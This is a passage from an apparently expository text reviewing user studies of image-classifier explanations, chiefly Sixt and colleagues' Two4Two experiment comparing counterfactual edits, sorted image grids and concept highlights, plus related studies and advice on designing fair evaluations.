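Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could work out which features a classifier used. They needed images with known biases, so they used the program described in *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), which draws two kinds of abstract animal. Each animal has a spine of four blocks and two pairs of legs. One pair points inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". Participants can learn the difference in minutes and have no prior knowledge of the animals, whereas with photographs they can confuse what they know about the subject with what the classifier uses.

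The position of the legs varied continuously, and in a narrow middle range both animals were equally likely. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the type of animal, but only where the legs already identified the animal. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to its type.

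A classifier may not learn a bias that researchers plant in its training data. Sixt and colleagues therefore generated pairs of images that differed in one factor and compared the classifier's outputs.

| Factor changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | Variation explained by a straight line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
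| Shape of the blocks | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

Changes to shape and bending flipped almost the same share of predictions, but the last column shows that changing the shape tended to move the logit in a consistent direction, while bending did not. Sixt and colleagues counted leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (rotation and bending) as irrelevant. Changing the background still flipped some predictions, so "irrelevant" here means that a factor had no consistent effect.

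They recruited 240 people with academic degrees, who watched tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Each person saw one of three displays:

- **A plain grid** showed 50 unedited images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- **Counterfactuals** used the same layout, but each row showed a single animal with edits that moved its score from one column to the next.
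- **Concepts** showed example images with highlighted regions. An algorithm had found these concepts in the network's internal activations.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task or copied their responses, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

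| Display | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Plain grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Before collecting the data, Sixt and colleagues predicted that people would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid. The overall difference was only 3.7 percentage points and not statistically significant ($p = 0.44$), though the study could have missed a modest benefit. People did clearly better with the grid than with the concepts. Those who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute, so the highlights seem to have misled them. Some said the highlighted region covered the whole animal, so they couldn't separate its colour from its shape.

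Counterfactuals were significantly better than the grid for finding the effects of leg position and colour. The colour result is more interesting because the bias was subtle. In two earlier studies, 43% of 30 people (Schuessler and colleagues) and 49% of 43 people (Sixt and colleagues' first experiment) found a colour bias using a sorted grid.

Some participants in the main study decided that colour was irrelevant because both animals appeared in red and in blue. They expected a relevant feature to separate the classes perfectly. A row of edits makes this mistake less likely because it shows one animal's colour changing along with the score.

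The counterfactuals were significantly worse for the background. Of the 62 people who saw them, 21 noticed that the background changed slightly, and 12 of these wrongly concluded that it was relevant. The change was a small side effect of the edits, which Sixt and colleagues measured with a trained oracle on a scale where each attribute ranges from about 0 to 1. The background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for leg position and 0.440 for colour.

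Counterfactuals reduced the share of people who missed the colour bias from 41% to 18%, but raised the share who wrongly suspected the background from 4% to 21%. This trade-off may be worth accepting in an audit, because an investigator can test a false suspicion on other images but won't test for a bias they haven't noticed. Showing the grid and the edits together might combine their advantages, but the study did not test this. Sixt and colleagues had not originally planned the comparisons for individual attributes, although they corrected them for multiple testing.

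The edits came from an unusual kind of classifier, an invertible neural network similar to a normalizing flow. A weighted sum of the code $\varphi(x)$ of an image $x$ gives the logit. To make an edit, the program adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the weights $w$ to the code and decodes the result:

$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\bigr).$$

This changes the logit by exactly $\alpha\,w^Tw$. The classifier is also the generator, so there is no reconstruction error and no second network that could add its own correlations. Most classifiers are not invertible, and explaining them with a GAN or diffusion model introduces both problems. However, a diffusion method with a mask might have left the background unchanged. The study therefore can't show how well people would do with edits from those generators, particularly on photographs.

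Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, take a different approach to the confusion about irrelevant features, using "alterfactual" images that change these features as much as possible while keeping the classifier's output the same. For a classifier of ankle boots and sneakers, for example, their GAN changes a shoe's colour to show that colour doesn't affect the classification.

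In a user study, alterfactual images helped people understand individual decisions better than counterfactual images did. The counterfactuals may have been at a disadvantage, since the classifier gave the intended label to only 87.7% of them, compared with 96.2% of the alterfactuals. Mertes and colleagues present the two kinds of image as complementary.

### Learning the task

A classifier that outperforms untrained people might be able to teach them. Goyal and colleagues tested this with the patch-swapping method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. In each session, a participant learned to distinguish two bird species from nine training images, then took a five-image test without help. After a wrong answer during training, one group saw the matching patches that distinguished the two birds. A second group saw a heatmap, and a third learned only that the answer was wrong.

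The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, who completed about six sessions each. Average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% without an explanation. The advantage over no explanation reached only 87% confidence, and the advantage over heatmaps 51%, both below the usual 95%. In a smaller study, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without. These results are encouraging, but both studies were too small to be conclusive.

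The experiment did not test generated images, and better bird recognition does not show that people understood the classifier. If the classifier had relied on a shortcut such as the background, an accurate explanation would have shown people how it worked but taught them an unreliable way to identify birds.

### How to design a fair test

A new explanation should help people more than a grid of ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. The grid needs no generator, and Sixt and colleagues' results show that it is hard to beat. The group that sees the explanation and the group that sees the grid should get the same number of images and equally good instructions. A third group could see edits made for a different classifier. If that group does just as well as the first, people are probably learning about the dataset rather than the classifier.

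To judge participants' answers, researchers need to know which features the classifier uses, so they have to plant a bias and then measure its effect one factor at a time. They should also include features that don't affect the classifier's output. In Sixt and colleagues' study, someone who called every attribute relevant would have scored 60%. Reporting missed biases and false alarms separately is therefore more informative than reporting an overall score.

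Participants should answer questions about the classifier, such as which features it uses or how it will label new images. The explanations should be hidden while they predict the labels. Asking whether they would deploy the classifier is less useful, because people in Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

If 59% of one group and 82% of another find a bias, as happened with colour, a study needs about 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 80% to 90%, takes about 200 people per group.

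Researchers also need to recruit extra people to replace those who don't follow the instructions. Sixt and colleagues excluded 145 people during their main study, for reasons such as failing a comprehension test twice, and removed another 48 at the end. They estimate that comparing one explanation with the grid would cost about £1,400. That is little compared with the cost of the computing time some generators need, and it would be worth spending on a study with photographs, a planted shortcut and edits from a current diffusion model.
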